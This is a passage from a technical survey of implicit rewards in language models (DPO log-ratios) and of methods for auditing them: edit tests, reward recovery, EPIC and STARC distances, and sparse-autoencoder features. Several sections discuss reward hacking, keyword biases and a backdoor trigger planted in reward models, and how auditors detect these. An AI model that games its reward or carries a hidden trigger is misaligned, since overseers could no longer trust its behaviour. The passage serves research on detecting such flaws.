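A token's log-ratio also doesn't measure how the score would change without that token. Removing "Probably" from "Probably by car" lowers the total by about 2.1, not by 1.39, because the log-ratios of the words after it change too. Scoring the complete response with and without a word is a safer way to find out what it contributes.

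### Scoring the steps of an agent

An agent's record mixes the model's own tokens with tool outputs and messages from users. Only the model's tokens are its actions, so only their log-ratios belong in the score. Oh and colleagues show that this changes what the sum means. When a model writes text alone, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the V terms cancel between steps. When a tool or user responds unpredictably, the reward for a step is

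r(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] + V(s) − (average of V over possible next states)

The next state can be better or worse than this average, so the V terms no longer cancel. Suppose an agent calls a flight search that works half the time. A working search improves the agent's prospects, but the log-ratio reflects only the decision to call the search. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called an advantage, which is how much better an action is than what was expected at that point. It is suited to judging decisions, but it leaves out luck, which also affects whether the agent succeeds.

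Oh and colleagues tested this on public models trained by reinforcement learning, using earlier checkpoints as references. They sampled eight attempts at each task and kept the highest-scoring one. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over four benchmarks of tool use, online shopping and customer service.

| How the attempt was chosen | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 33.1 | 54.7 |
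| Best general-purpose trained reward model | 33.6 | 54.9 |
| Log-ratio | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Best possible choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

The gains came mostly from online shopping and airline customer service. On AgentDojo, a set of general tasks with tools, choosing by log-ratio did worse than running the model once without randomness. Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which makes the results look better. They report, however, that one fixed rule still beat the other methods.

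Log-ratios could also predict which attempts would fail. On airline tasks, a successful attempt scored higher than a failed one 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, with a standard error of roughly 7 points because there were only 50 attempts per model. On retail tasks, the figures were 66% to 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly better than the log-ratios at judging the attempts for three of the four models.

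The proof that log-ratios are advantages assumes that the trained model is exactly optimal for its reward and reference. Oh and colleagues concede that this is hard to check for public models. But every model is optimal for its own implicit reward, so its log-ratios are always advantages for some reward. The benchmark results are the evidence that this reward is related to success. After preference-free training, the log-ratio would instead measure whether an action is more typical of the demonstrators than of the negatives, so it would identify good decisions only if the demonstrators made better decisions than those in the negatives.

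### Reading a reward from one model

A proposal from 2025 dispenses with the reference. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls the result an endogenous reward and sets out its assumptions. The training text must consist of near-optimal expert demonstrations, and adding a token must have only one possible outcome. Under these assumptions, a model's logits (its scores for the next token before normalisation) are the long-run values Q of each token, and a formula known as the inverse soft Bellman operator turns them into a reward:

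r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), where V(s′) = log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)), summed over every possible next token a′

We can add this up over a response. The log-probability of a token is Q(s, a) − V(s), so with no discounting and no value after the end marker, the terms in V cancel and leave

total reward = log π(y | x) + V(x)

Because V(x) depends only on the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks complete responses to the same prompt exactly as the model's log-likelihood does. After perfect supervised fine-tuning, that log-likelihood would be log p, which measures how common a response is among the demonstrations and treats all other behaviour as equally easy. It also tends to penalise longer responses, since each extra token lowers the likelihood.

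The rewards of single tokens are less certain. Adding a constant to every logit at one position leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so next-token training can't determine that constant. But the constant changes Q and V, and therefore how credit is divided between neighbouring tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues note that rewards that differ only in this way lead to the same behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026), which uses the same way of reading out rewards to improve a model's reasoning, concludes that the logits are identical to the long-run values, but next-token training doesn't guarantee this.

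The assumption that experts are near-optimal is also doubtful for web text, which contains many common mistakes. Log-likelihood did poorly in the captioning experiments. Subtracting a reference model's log-probability helps by removing the part of the score that both models share for reasons unrelated to the training. In an airline task studied by Oh and colleagues, plain log-probability gave low scores to correct tool calls, probably because such strings are rarer than ordinary prose. The log-ratio gave them positive scores.

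### Accuracy on new kinds of data

The reward may still rank unseen responses incorrectly. The original DPO paper by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues left open how well implicit rewards generalise, and most later evidence also comes from preference-trained models. Researchers usually compare the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which is the same language model with a linear head that outputs a single number. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

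Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one preference dataset at a time. They then tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaging their results over the three models and three training sets gives these accuracies in percent.

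| Reward | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 76.7 | 63.5 |
| Explicit | 76.6 | 66.3 |

The implicit reward and the explicit reward model do equally well on the training dataset. On other datasets, the explicit model won more than 90% of the comparisons, and Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward trailed by 3% on average and 7% at most. Changing the dataset had a larger effect, lowering the scores of both by at least 10 points.

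They also changed the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, and had a different model answer them. The implicit reward did worse in both cases. But with a 2-billion-parameter model trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward was about a point more accurate on two of the other datasets and nearly four points more accurate on RewardBench.

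Small differences in accuracy can grow when the reward labels new training data. Lin and colleagues trained a model with DPO, used a reward to pick the best and worst of its new responses, and trained it again on those pairs. After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Dependence on particular words

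Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the deficit to the implicit reward's reliance on the specific words in a response. They worked out how one training step on a pair of responses changes the reward of another response. For an explicit reward model with fixed internal representations, the change depends only on how similar the responses' representations are. For an implicit reward, it also depends on whether the responses share tokens.

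This happens because the probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens sum to one, so raising one lowers others. Suppose training raises the probability of "agree" after "Yes, I". The probability of "agree" also rises in similar contexts, such as after "Sure, I", and other likely words there, such as "concur", become less likely. The reward of "Sure, I concur" can therefore fall, even though that response means the same as the preferred one.

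This effect was large in a small experiment by Razin and colleagues. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained models to prefer agreement. The explicit and implicit rewards were both perfectly accurate on these responses, even with new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, so it almost always scored the disagreeing responses higher.

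They then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on larger datasets. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, the wording changes were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, the wording change was another set of mathematics problems, and the new subjects were general instructions and code.

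| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | .752 | .646 |
| UltraFeedback | Different wording | .665 | .602 |
| UltraFeedback | Different subject | .621 | .720 |
| RewardMATH | Same dataset | .971 | .972 |
| RewardMATH | Different wording | .988 | .515 |
| RewardMATH | Different subject | .505 | .517 |

Surprisingly, the implicit reward in the third row was ten points more accurate than the explicit one on a new subject. Lin and colleagues found the opposite in a similar test. Their 2-billion-parameter model, also trained on UltraFeedback, scored 72% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the implicit reward and 83% with the explicit one. The implicit scores are almost the same in both studies, so the results differ mainly in the explicit scores. The studies used different models and partly different test questions, and neither explains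 the result.

Razin and colleagues also show that a model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out a popular explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must do both. They trained a model to tell whether a route through a graph visits every point once and returns to the start. It was right on 99.3% of new pairs but could not produce one correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's. If training raises the probability of a correct route from one in a trillion to ten in a trillion, its reward rises by β log 10, yet the model will still almost never write it. Dropping the reference model from the score did not close the gap with explicit reward models.

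### Fitting random labels

In a harsher test, reported in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) randomly chose which response in each training pair of a conversation dataset to label as preferred, so there was nothing to learn from the labels. They then trained an implicit and an explicit reward from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model for three passes through the data.

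The implicit reward fitted the random labels almost perfectly, with a training loss close to zero, while the explicit model's loss stayed near the level of guessing. On validation pairs with the original labels, the implicit reward's loss rose well above that level, so memorising the random labels had made its predictions confidently wrong. The pattern held for every scale factor tested.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to flexibility. The explicit head has about 2,000 weights and outputs one number, while the language model's output layer has about 103 million and contributes a separate log-ratio at every token. This is plausible, but the test may show which reward memorises labels sooner rather than which is able to memorise them. If the rest of the network was trained too, it has more than enough parameters to memorise labels through a single head, given enough time. In either case,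 a low training loss is weak evidence that an implicit reward has learned anything general.

The same weakness appears with real labels. Zhang and colleagues generated between 2 and 16 responses to each prompt, used each reward to pick the best and worst, and compared the picks with those of a larger reward model. The explicit reward was more accurate for every number of responses.

### Where log-ratios score well

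The results for agents show that log-ratios can be useful scores. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) also reports a strong linear correlation between implicit and explicit rewards. The method trains small models with DPO, then generates text by favouring tokens that are more likely under the trained model than under the reference model. Training larger models on this text worked better than training them on the small models' ordinary output.

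These studies mostly score responses from the model that supplies the reward, or from its close relatives. Such responses use familiar wording, which avoids the main weakness that Razin and colleagues identified. Familiar wording can't be the whole explanation, because in the tests by Oh and colleagues, the smaller Gemma model's log-ratios also predicted the success of attempts by two Qwen models. A successful attempt outscored a failed one about 75% of the time for one Qwen model and 73% for the other.

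A correlation over ordinary samples doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring response is the best. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial responses at each step, to find summaries with high probability under their DPO model. By their derivation, this amounts to searching for a high reward with the KL penalty included. Five beams improved the win rate by 10 to 15%. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

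### What applies to preference-free training

The competition between tokens should carry over to SPIN, because Razin and colleagues' derivation uses the logistic loss and the way a language model computes probabilities, and SPIN has both. The gradient is the same whether a person preferred the first response or a demonstrator wrote it. SPACE uses a different loss, but its training steps also raise and lower log-probabilities, so its tokens should compete in the same way.

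A good measure of preference should give a paraphrase about the same score as the original, but a density ratio should score them differently if the demonstrators use one wording more than the other. When a SPIN model gives "Sure, I concur" a low reward, it may have generalised badly, or it may have learned correctly that the demonstrators never write this way. Accuracy on preference pairs can't distinguish these explanations, but accuracy on held-out demonstrations and negatives can, because it tests the comparison that training was meant to teach.

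The capacity to memorise should carry over as well, since it comes from the model, not the labels. Preference-free training has no mislabelled pairs, because we know where every response came from. But a model can still memorise individual demonstrations, and SPIN and SPACE reuse the same ones in every round. New negatives in each round make the negatives harder to memorise, but they don't stop the model from memorising the demonstrations.

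The accuracy figures should not be carried over. The most direct evidence against this is the test by Li, Li and colleagues described earlier, in which log-ratios ranked preferred responses above rejected ones less often than chance after supervised fine-tuning and SPIN, and only somewhat more often with their own method. None of these models was trained on rejected responses. SPIN used the model's own samples as negatives, so its reward was fitted to a different comparison from the one tested.

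## Auditing the reward

Auditors can test which properties of a response raise its implicit reward, which accuracy on preference pairs doesn't show. The tests they can run depend on their access. An outsider may have only samples from the trained model and its reference model, while the developer can compute log-probabilities, look inside the network and repeat the training. The tests that need the least access come first below. None of them can show that the model pursues the reward, since every model is optimal for its own implicit reward.

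### Recovering a reward from samples

An auditor who can sample from both models but can't see their log-probabilities can still estimate the implicit reward by giving both models the same prompts and training a separate network to tell the trained model's responses from the reference model's. This is ranking NCE with the trained model π as the data and the reference model π₀ as the noise, so the best score is log(π/π₀) plus a prompt-dependent shift. Multiplying this score by the scale factor gives the implicit reward. An auditor who has the log-probabilities can compute the reward directly and needs the separate network only if that network is easier to inspect.

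Three studies recovered rewards from samples. All three audited models trained by reinforcement learning against a known reward, so the researchers could compare the recovered reward with the known one. None audited a model trained by preference-free contrastive fine-tuning.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a toxicity classifier as the reward to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They then trained a linear layer to score non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, this recovered reward was right 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. But to choose these pairs, they had to know in advance that the reward depended on toxicity, which an auditor facing an unknown reward wouldn't know.

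Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the versions of the reward from 60 passes through the data. Eight versions classified the sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, and others gave large bonuses to non-toxic ones. They see this as evidence that the reward isn't identified. Much of the variation may be harmless, because shifting or rescaling the reward would produce similar differences without reordering any responses. The loss in their paper also keeps falling as the score gap grows, so it doesn't determine a scale.

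*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a distribution of plausible rewards, each a weighted sum of features from a frozen language model. The method starts with a normal distribution over the weights and updates it with pairs that contain one response from the trained model and one from the original. Every response then has an average reward and a variance, which measures how much the plausible rewards for that response differ.

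With Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, the average reward ranked 75% and 77% of pairs correctly when the training reward was low toxicity, and about 73% when it was helpfulness. These figures don't necessarily mean the reward is poor. Even the exact log(p/q) in the four-response example ranks a demonstration above a negative only 74% of the time (counting ties as half), because the two distributions overlap.

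The calibration figures are harder to interpret. The reported Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, is 0.053 for the 1-billion-parameter model on toxicity. A wrongly ranked pair has a predicted probability below 0.5, so its squared error is at least 0.25. If 25% of pairs are wrong, as the reported accuracy implies, the average can't be below 0.0625. The accuracy and the Brier score must therefore come from different pairs or use different definitions.

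Bou and colleagues updated the distribution in five rounds and found that it narrowed, which they interpret as reducing non-identifiability. The total log-variance fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. Averaged over the model's 2,048 features, this makes the range for each weight about 16% narrower. More data narrow the distribution within the family of rewards the auditor chose to consider, but they can't resolve what would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data, such as the demonstrator's base behaviour.

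The variance may still be a useful warning. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance separated the resulting responses from normal ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier reached only 0.55 to 0.58. But the variance of a weighted sum grows almost automatically as features move away from their training averages, so a high value shows that a text is unfamiliar, not that the reward depends on the keyword.

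In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the ranking NCE method described above, with a transformer as the scoring network. The recovered reward correlated with the true one at 0.89 or higher in every configuration they tried. They acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same model and aim only to find one that explains how the model changed.

When recovery fails, the recovered reward does no better than chance on held-out pairs. For example, after reinforcement learning went badly for the smaller model, the reward that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered from it was right only 50% of the time. This could happen because the two models barely differ or because the scoring network can't represent the difference.

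### Edit tests

An auditor with access to log-probabilities can change one property of a response and see how the score changes. In the four-response example with the base model's samples as negatives, correcting a wrong answer raises log(p/q) by 1.39, and making a curt answer polite raises it by 1.50. With style-matched negatives, the politeness edit should have no effect. If it changes the score, either the negatives don't match the demonstrations in style or training has not reached its target. The auditor should write down the expected change before running the test.

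Editing can also lower a score by making the text less natural. To separate this effect from the property's, we can add the property to some responses and remove it from others. If the property raises the score by t and editing lowers it by e, then adding the property changes the score by t − e, and removing it changes the score by −t − e. For example, if adding a hedge raises the score by 0.9 and removing one lowers it by 1.5, then t is 1.2 and e is 0.3. This assumes that both edits make the text equally unnatural.

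The linear heads that Li, Fan and colleagues trained on altered captions show why this control is necessary. When the researchers planted a single error in a caption, every scorer they tested ranked the original above the altered copy at least 93% of the time. They also made edits that kept the caption true. The head on the 2-billion-parameter model ranked the original higher 51.2% of the time, as we would expect if harmless edits had no consistent effect on its scores. The head on the 8-billion-parameter model did so only 29.1% of the time, so it usually ranked the edited version higher. Plain log-likelihood ranked the original higher 91% of the time, so it could pass the planted-error test mostly by giving unedited text higher scores.

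A reward can pass both tests and still be poor at choosing between separately written responses. The heads barely helped find the most truthful of 16 real captions. The average penalty for a planted error was only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores within a set of captions. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a caption with such an error would score below a separately written caption without it only about 58% to 78% of the time. Differences in wording, length and detail account for the rest of the score, and they cancel only when we compare a caption with a copy of itself that contains the error.

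*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a similar discrepancy. In paired tests, four preference-trained reward models usually scored responses lower if they contained the keyword "AI". But when the researchers used these models to choose among many sampled responses, the biased responses had higher average rewards. The paired test isolates the keyword, whereas in real samples the keyword can occur with other properties that raise the reward. Even in the paired test, the implicit reward of a model trained with DPO was higher for the biased response 74.4% of the time.

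Auditors should therefore run edit tests together with a test on unedited responses to the same prompt, and in both measure the size of the score changes as well as the share of responses that win. Even if the original scores higher than the edited version half the time, the edits could still change the reward a lot in both directions.

Edit tests also cover only the properties that someone thought to change. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for finding such properties by testing possible explanations with edited responses. The method found six possible biases in preference-trained reward models. The researchers then made training pairs in which they had added one of these biases to the rejected response without changing its quality. Fine-tuning on these pairs improved three reward models on two benchmarks of bias and reward hacking. This is some evidence that these biases are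 real, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

An auditor may have two rewards for the same responses, for example from two training seeds or from a direct calculation and a recovered reward. Subtracting one from the other would count differences in shift and scale that don't affect which response is best. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a distance called EPIC that ignores them. It first converts each reward to a standard form that potential shaping can't change. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of cases, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

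distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites. For complete responses, shaping can only shift all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, so putting rewards in standard form amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward.

The table applies this to the rewards from the four-response example, with equal weight on each response.

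| Negatives behind the two rewards | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and style-matched | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Base model and correctness-matched | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Style-matched and correctness-matched | 0.00 | 0.71 |

The distance between two rewards depends on which responses we include. If we included only the polite answers A and C, the distance in the first row would be zero, because the two rewards compared there differ only in how they value politeness.

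*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore how a reward varies across an action's possible outcomes, as long as the average is the same. Suppose a flight search works half the time. One reward gives 2 when it works and 0 when it fails, while another gives 1 either way. Searching earns an average of 1 under both, so STARC treats the two rewards as equal, but EPIC does not. This difference matters mainly for agents that use tools.

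Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small distance is also necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, which is the most we can lose under one reward by optimising the other. They showed that EPIC lacks this guarantee when we measure regret relative to the range of achievable rewards. In small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

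STARC's advantage depends on knowing or sampling from the environment where the reward will be used. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work without this information, and they point out that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. For example, if actions don't affect what happens, regret is zero whatever the rewards are.

Both distances ignore the reward's scale, which matters when training includes a KL penalty of fixed strength. In the four-response example, optimizing the reward log(p/q) from the base model with β = 1 gives the correct, polite answer A a probability of 60%. Doubling the reward raises this to 88%, although the distance between the two rewards is zero by either measure.

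EPIC's upper bound on regret also gets looser as optimisation produces responses that were rare in the coverage distribution. If the optimised model produces a response a million times as often as it appears in that distribution, the bound is at least a million times as loose.

Noise in the estimate can also look like a real difference. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped version of itself, so the true distance was zero. They estimated it as 0.90, compared with 1.71 for the opposite reward. An auditor should first measure the distance between two equivalent rewards to see how much distance noise alone produces. Even a reliable distance doesn't show which of two rewards is right, and two similar rewards may share a mistake.

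### Optimising the reward again

We can also use the reward to train a model and examine its outputs. If we start from the original reference model π₀ and keep the original scale β, the test is uninformative because the optimum is the trained model π itself, whatever reward it learned. A useful test needs a different starting model ρ. With the same β, the optimum is then proportional to ρ × (π/π₀).

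For example, suppose the four-response example had a fifth response E, a piece of nonsense that the base model writes once in a billion responses, and training accidentally raised this to once in ten million. E's log-ratio would be log 100 = 4.6, far above A's 1.10, but E would be too rare to show up in samples from either model. A starting model that writes E 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model would write E about half the time after optimisation. An EPIC comparison based on samples from the original models would almost certainly have missed E's high reward.

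In a failure of this kind, the reward rises while the responses get worse. We can sometimes find such a failure without reinforcement learning, by sampling many responses from the new model and selecting among them with probability proportional to exp(r/β). With enough samples, this gives the same distribution as the optimum. But it finds only responses that the new model already writes fairly often, while reinforcement learning can find rarer ones.

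Gleave and colleagues warn that this test can make a good reward look bad because the optimiser failed, or a bad reward look good because the test didn't include the options that the reward misranks. If people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third, the model will still choose A, and the error will appear only when A is unavailable. Testing several starting models and different kinds of prompts makes such an error easier to find.

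If the reward is recovered as a separate network, even training on it from the original starting model can give useful evidence, because the network may have estimated the log-ratio badly. Beigi and colleagues found that models trained on their recovered rewards were about as good as the audited models, with win rates within two percentage points of 50%.

Joselowitz and colleagues obtained mixed results. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation, in percent.

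| Training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| With the true reward | 6.7 | 22.2 |
| With the recovered reward | 6.2 | 22.3 |
| With a reward recovered from a badly trained model | 16.5 | 23.6 |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the true one for the smaller model. The comparison is much weaker for the larger model, where even the true reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points.

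Bou and colleagues found a clearer failure when they trained the original 1-billion-parameter model on the reward from their first round of updates. Its continuations became fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words but no longer made sense. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward and kept the text coherent. Accuracy on pairs might not have revealed the problem, since in a separate comparison a reward fitted in one round ranked 76% of pairs correctly and one fitted over five rounds ranked 75% correctly.

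### Inspecting features

Auditors with access to a model's internal activations can look for the features that affect a reward. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label an item by reading the texts that activate it most.

Beigi and colleagues applied one to their recovered reward. The last layer of their scoring network is linear, so the total is approximately a sum of separate contributions, one for each active feature:

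reward ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + constant

Here f is how active a feature is, and w is its fixed effect on the reward. To find features behind reward hacking, researchers collected examples of known hacks and looked for features whose contribution to the reward on those examples was at least two standard deviations above normal. These features identified hacked responses with over 90% precision. The method needs examples of the hack, so it may miss hacks that nobody has noticed.

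*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study edits that keep a response's meaning but reverse a reward model's preference. It tested four preference-trained reward models with paraphrases and with added phrases, such as a statement that the response is safe. On a harmlessness dataset, a classifier using the sparse features recognised the reversing paraphrases with 92% to 95% accuracy, compared with 51% to 56% using the ordinary activations.

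The sparse features may not explain all of this gap. The researchers averaged the ordinary activations over all tokens before classifying them, which can hide a change at a single word. The autoencoder processed each token before the averaging, so it could preserve such a change.

Recognising a reversal is also easier than explaining it. When the researchers suppressed the features that the edits had activated most, the reward models recovered the right preference for only 26% to 44% of the paraphrased pairs. If those features had been the whole cause, suppressing them should have corrected nearly all the pairs. Suppression also lowered one model's accuracy on a general benchmark from 83% to 60%. It worked much better on a backdoor, a trigger word planted during training to reverse preferences. In that case, it restored 95% of the preferences.

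An auditor should change a feature and check whether the reward moves as predicted. If the feature is active but changing it has little effect on the reward, its label may be accurate while the claim that it drives the reward is wrong.

This method is harder to apply to the implicit reward of a language model. The reward is a sum of log-ratios between two models over many tokens, so no single activation vector contains it. An auditor could train a separate network to predict the log-ratio and decompose that network instead. The features would explain the separate network, so the auditor would have to confirm with edit tests that they affect the original log-ratio in the same way.

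### Training against two noise distributions

A developer with the original demonstrations can run a stronger check on training by repeating it with different negatives. This check follows from the theory of density ratios. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards learned against the noise distributions q₁ and q₂, both expressed in units of log(p/q). At the optimum,

r₁ = log p − log q₁ + c₁(x)

r₂ = log p − log q₂ + c₂(x)

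Subtracting one from the other removes p:

r₁ − r₂ = log(q₂/q₁) + a prompt-dependent shift

If both sets of negatives come from language models whose probabilities we can compute, we can compute the right-hand side without knowing p. In the table, we check the formula for A and B, with the base model as q₁ and the style-matched negatives as q₂.

| Response | r₁ | r₂ | r₁ − r₂ | log(q₂/q₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
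| A: correct, polite | 1.10 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| B: correct, curt | −0.41 | 0.47 | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Gap between A and B | 1.50 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The two gaps of 1.50 agree. In a real audit, we would compute both gaps for many held-out response pairs and plot one against the other. The points should lie on a line with a slope of 1. If both runs stopped early and learned gaps only half the correct size, the slope would be 0.5. If the points were scattered, at least one run would have estimated its reward badly. Training a third run with another noise distribution can help find which one, because a single faulty run would disagree with both of the others.

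The check is simpler when each run uses its noise distribution as the reference model and the loss has p as its optimum, as in SPACE. The difference between the rewards is then log(q₂/q₁) + log(π₁/π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the trained models. The runs pass the check only if π₁ = π₂, so we can compare their log-probabilities directly.

A mismatch indicates an estimation error if the probabilities were computed under the same distribution the negatives were sampled from. They were not if, for instance, the developer discarded unlikely tokens during sampling.

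Agreement between the runs is weaker evidence, because p cancels, and so does any error in p that both runs share. For example, both runs would still pass if they had memorised the same demonstrations and overestimated A's reward by 1. Agreement also gives no evidence about the demonstrator's values, because the formula contains only the two noise distributions.

### What an audit report should state

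Li, Fan and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a reward model state which pairs it was trained on. For an implicit reward, the report also needs to state the loss, the reference model and the scale, because changing any of these can change the reward's value even when the training pairs stay the same. The table shows an example of a short audit report, with invented entries.

| Item | Example entry |
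|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50,000 answers by paid writers, one per prompt, mostly under 300 words |
| Negatives | One sample per prompt from the base model, drawn independently at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens |
| Loss | Pairwise logistic loss, one round, λ = 1, two passes through the data |
| Scale | λ log(π/π₀), summed over tokens including the end marker |
| Reference | The exact checkpoint from which training started |
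| Tests | Correcting an error raised the score by 1.3 on average (1.4 expected). Rewording changed it by up to 0.6. The two-noise check gave a slope of 0.8. |
| Responses not covered | Answers over 300 words, languages other than English, tool use, and text from unrelated models |

The entry for negatives should include whether each one was an edited copy of its demonstration or an independent response, and whether harder negatives were selected. If training used several rounds of self-play, the report should identify the model used in each round and whether the reward covers only the last round or all of them.

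Test results should include failures and the size of each effect. In the example, a slope of 0.8 suggests that the learned gaps are about 20% too small. Rewording an answer can change its score by almost half as much as correcting an error does, so a small score difference between two answers may reflect only their wording.

The list of uncovered responses should be specific enough for a reader to recognise one. It should include any kind of response that was rare among both the demonstrations and the negatives, because the loss constrains the reward of such responses only weakly. Anyone who wants to use the reward on them would have to rerun the edit tests on them and check how well the reward works for choosing among real samples.
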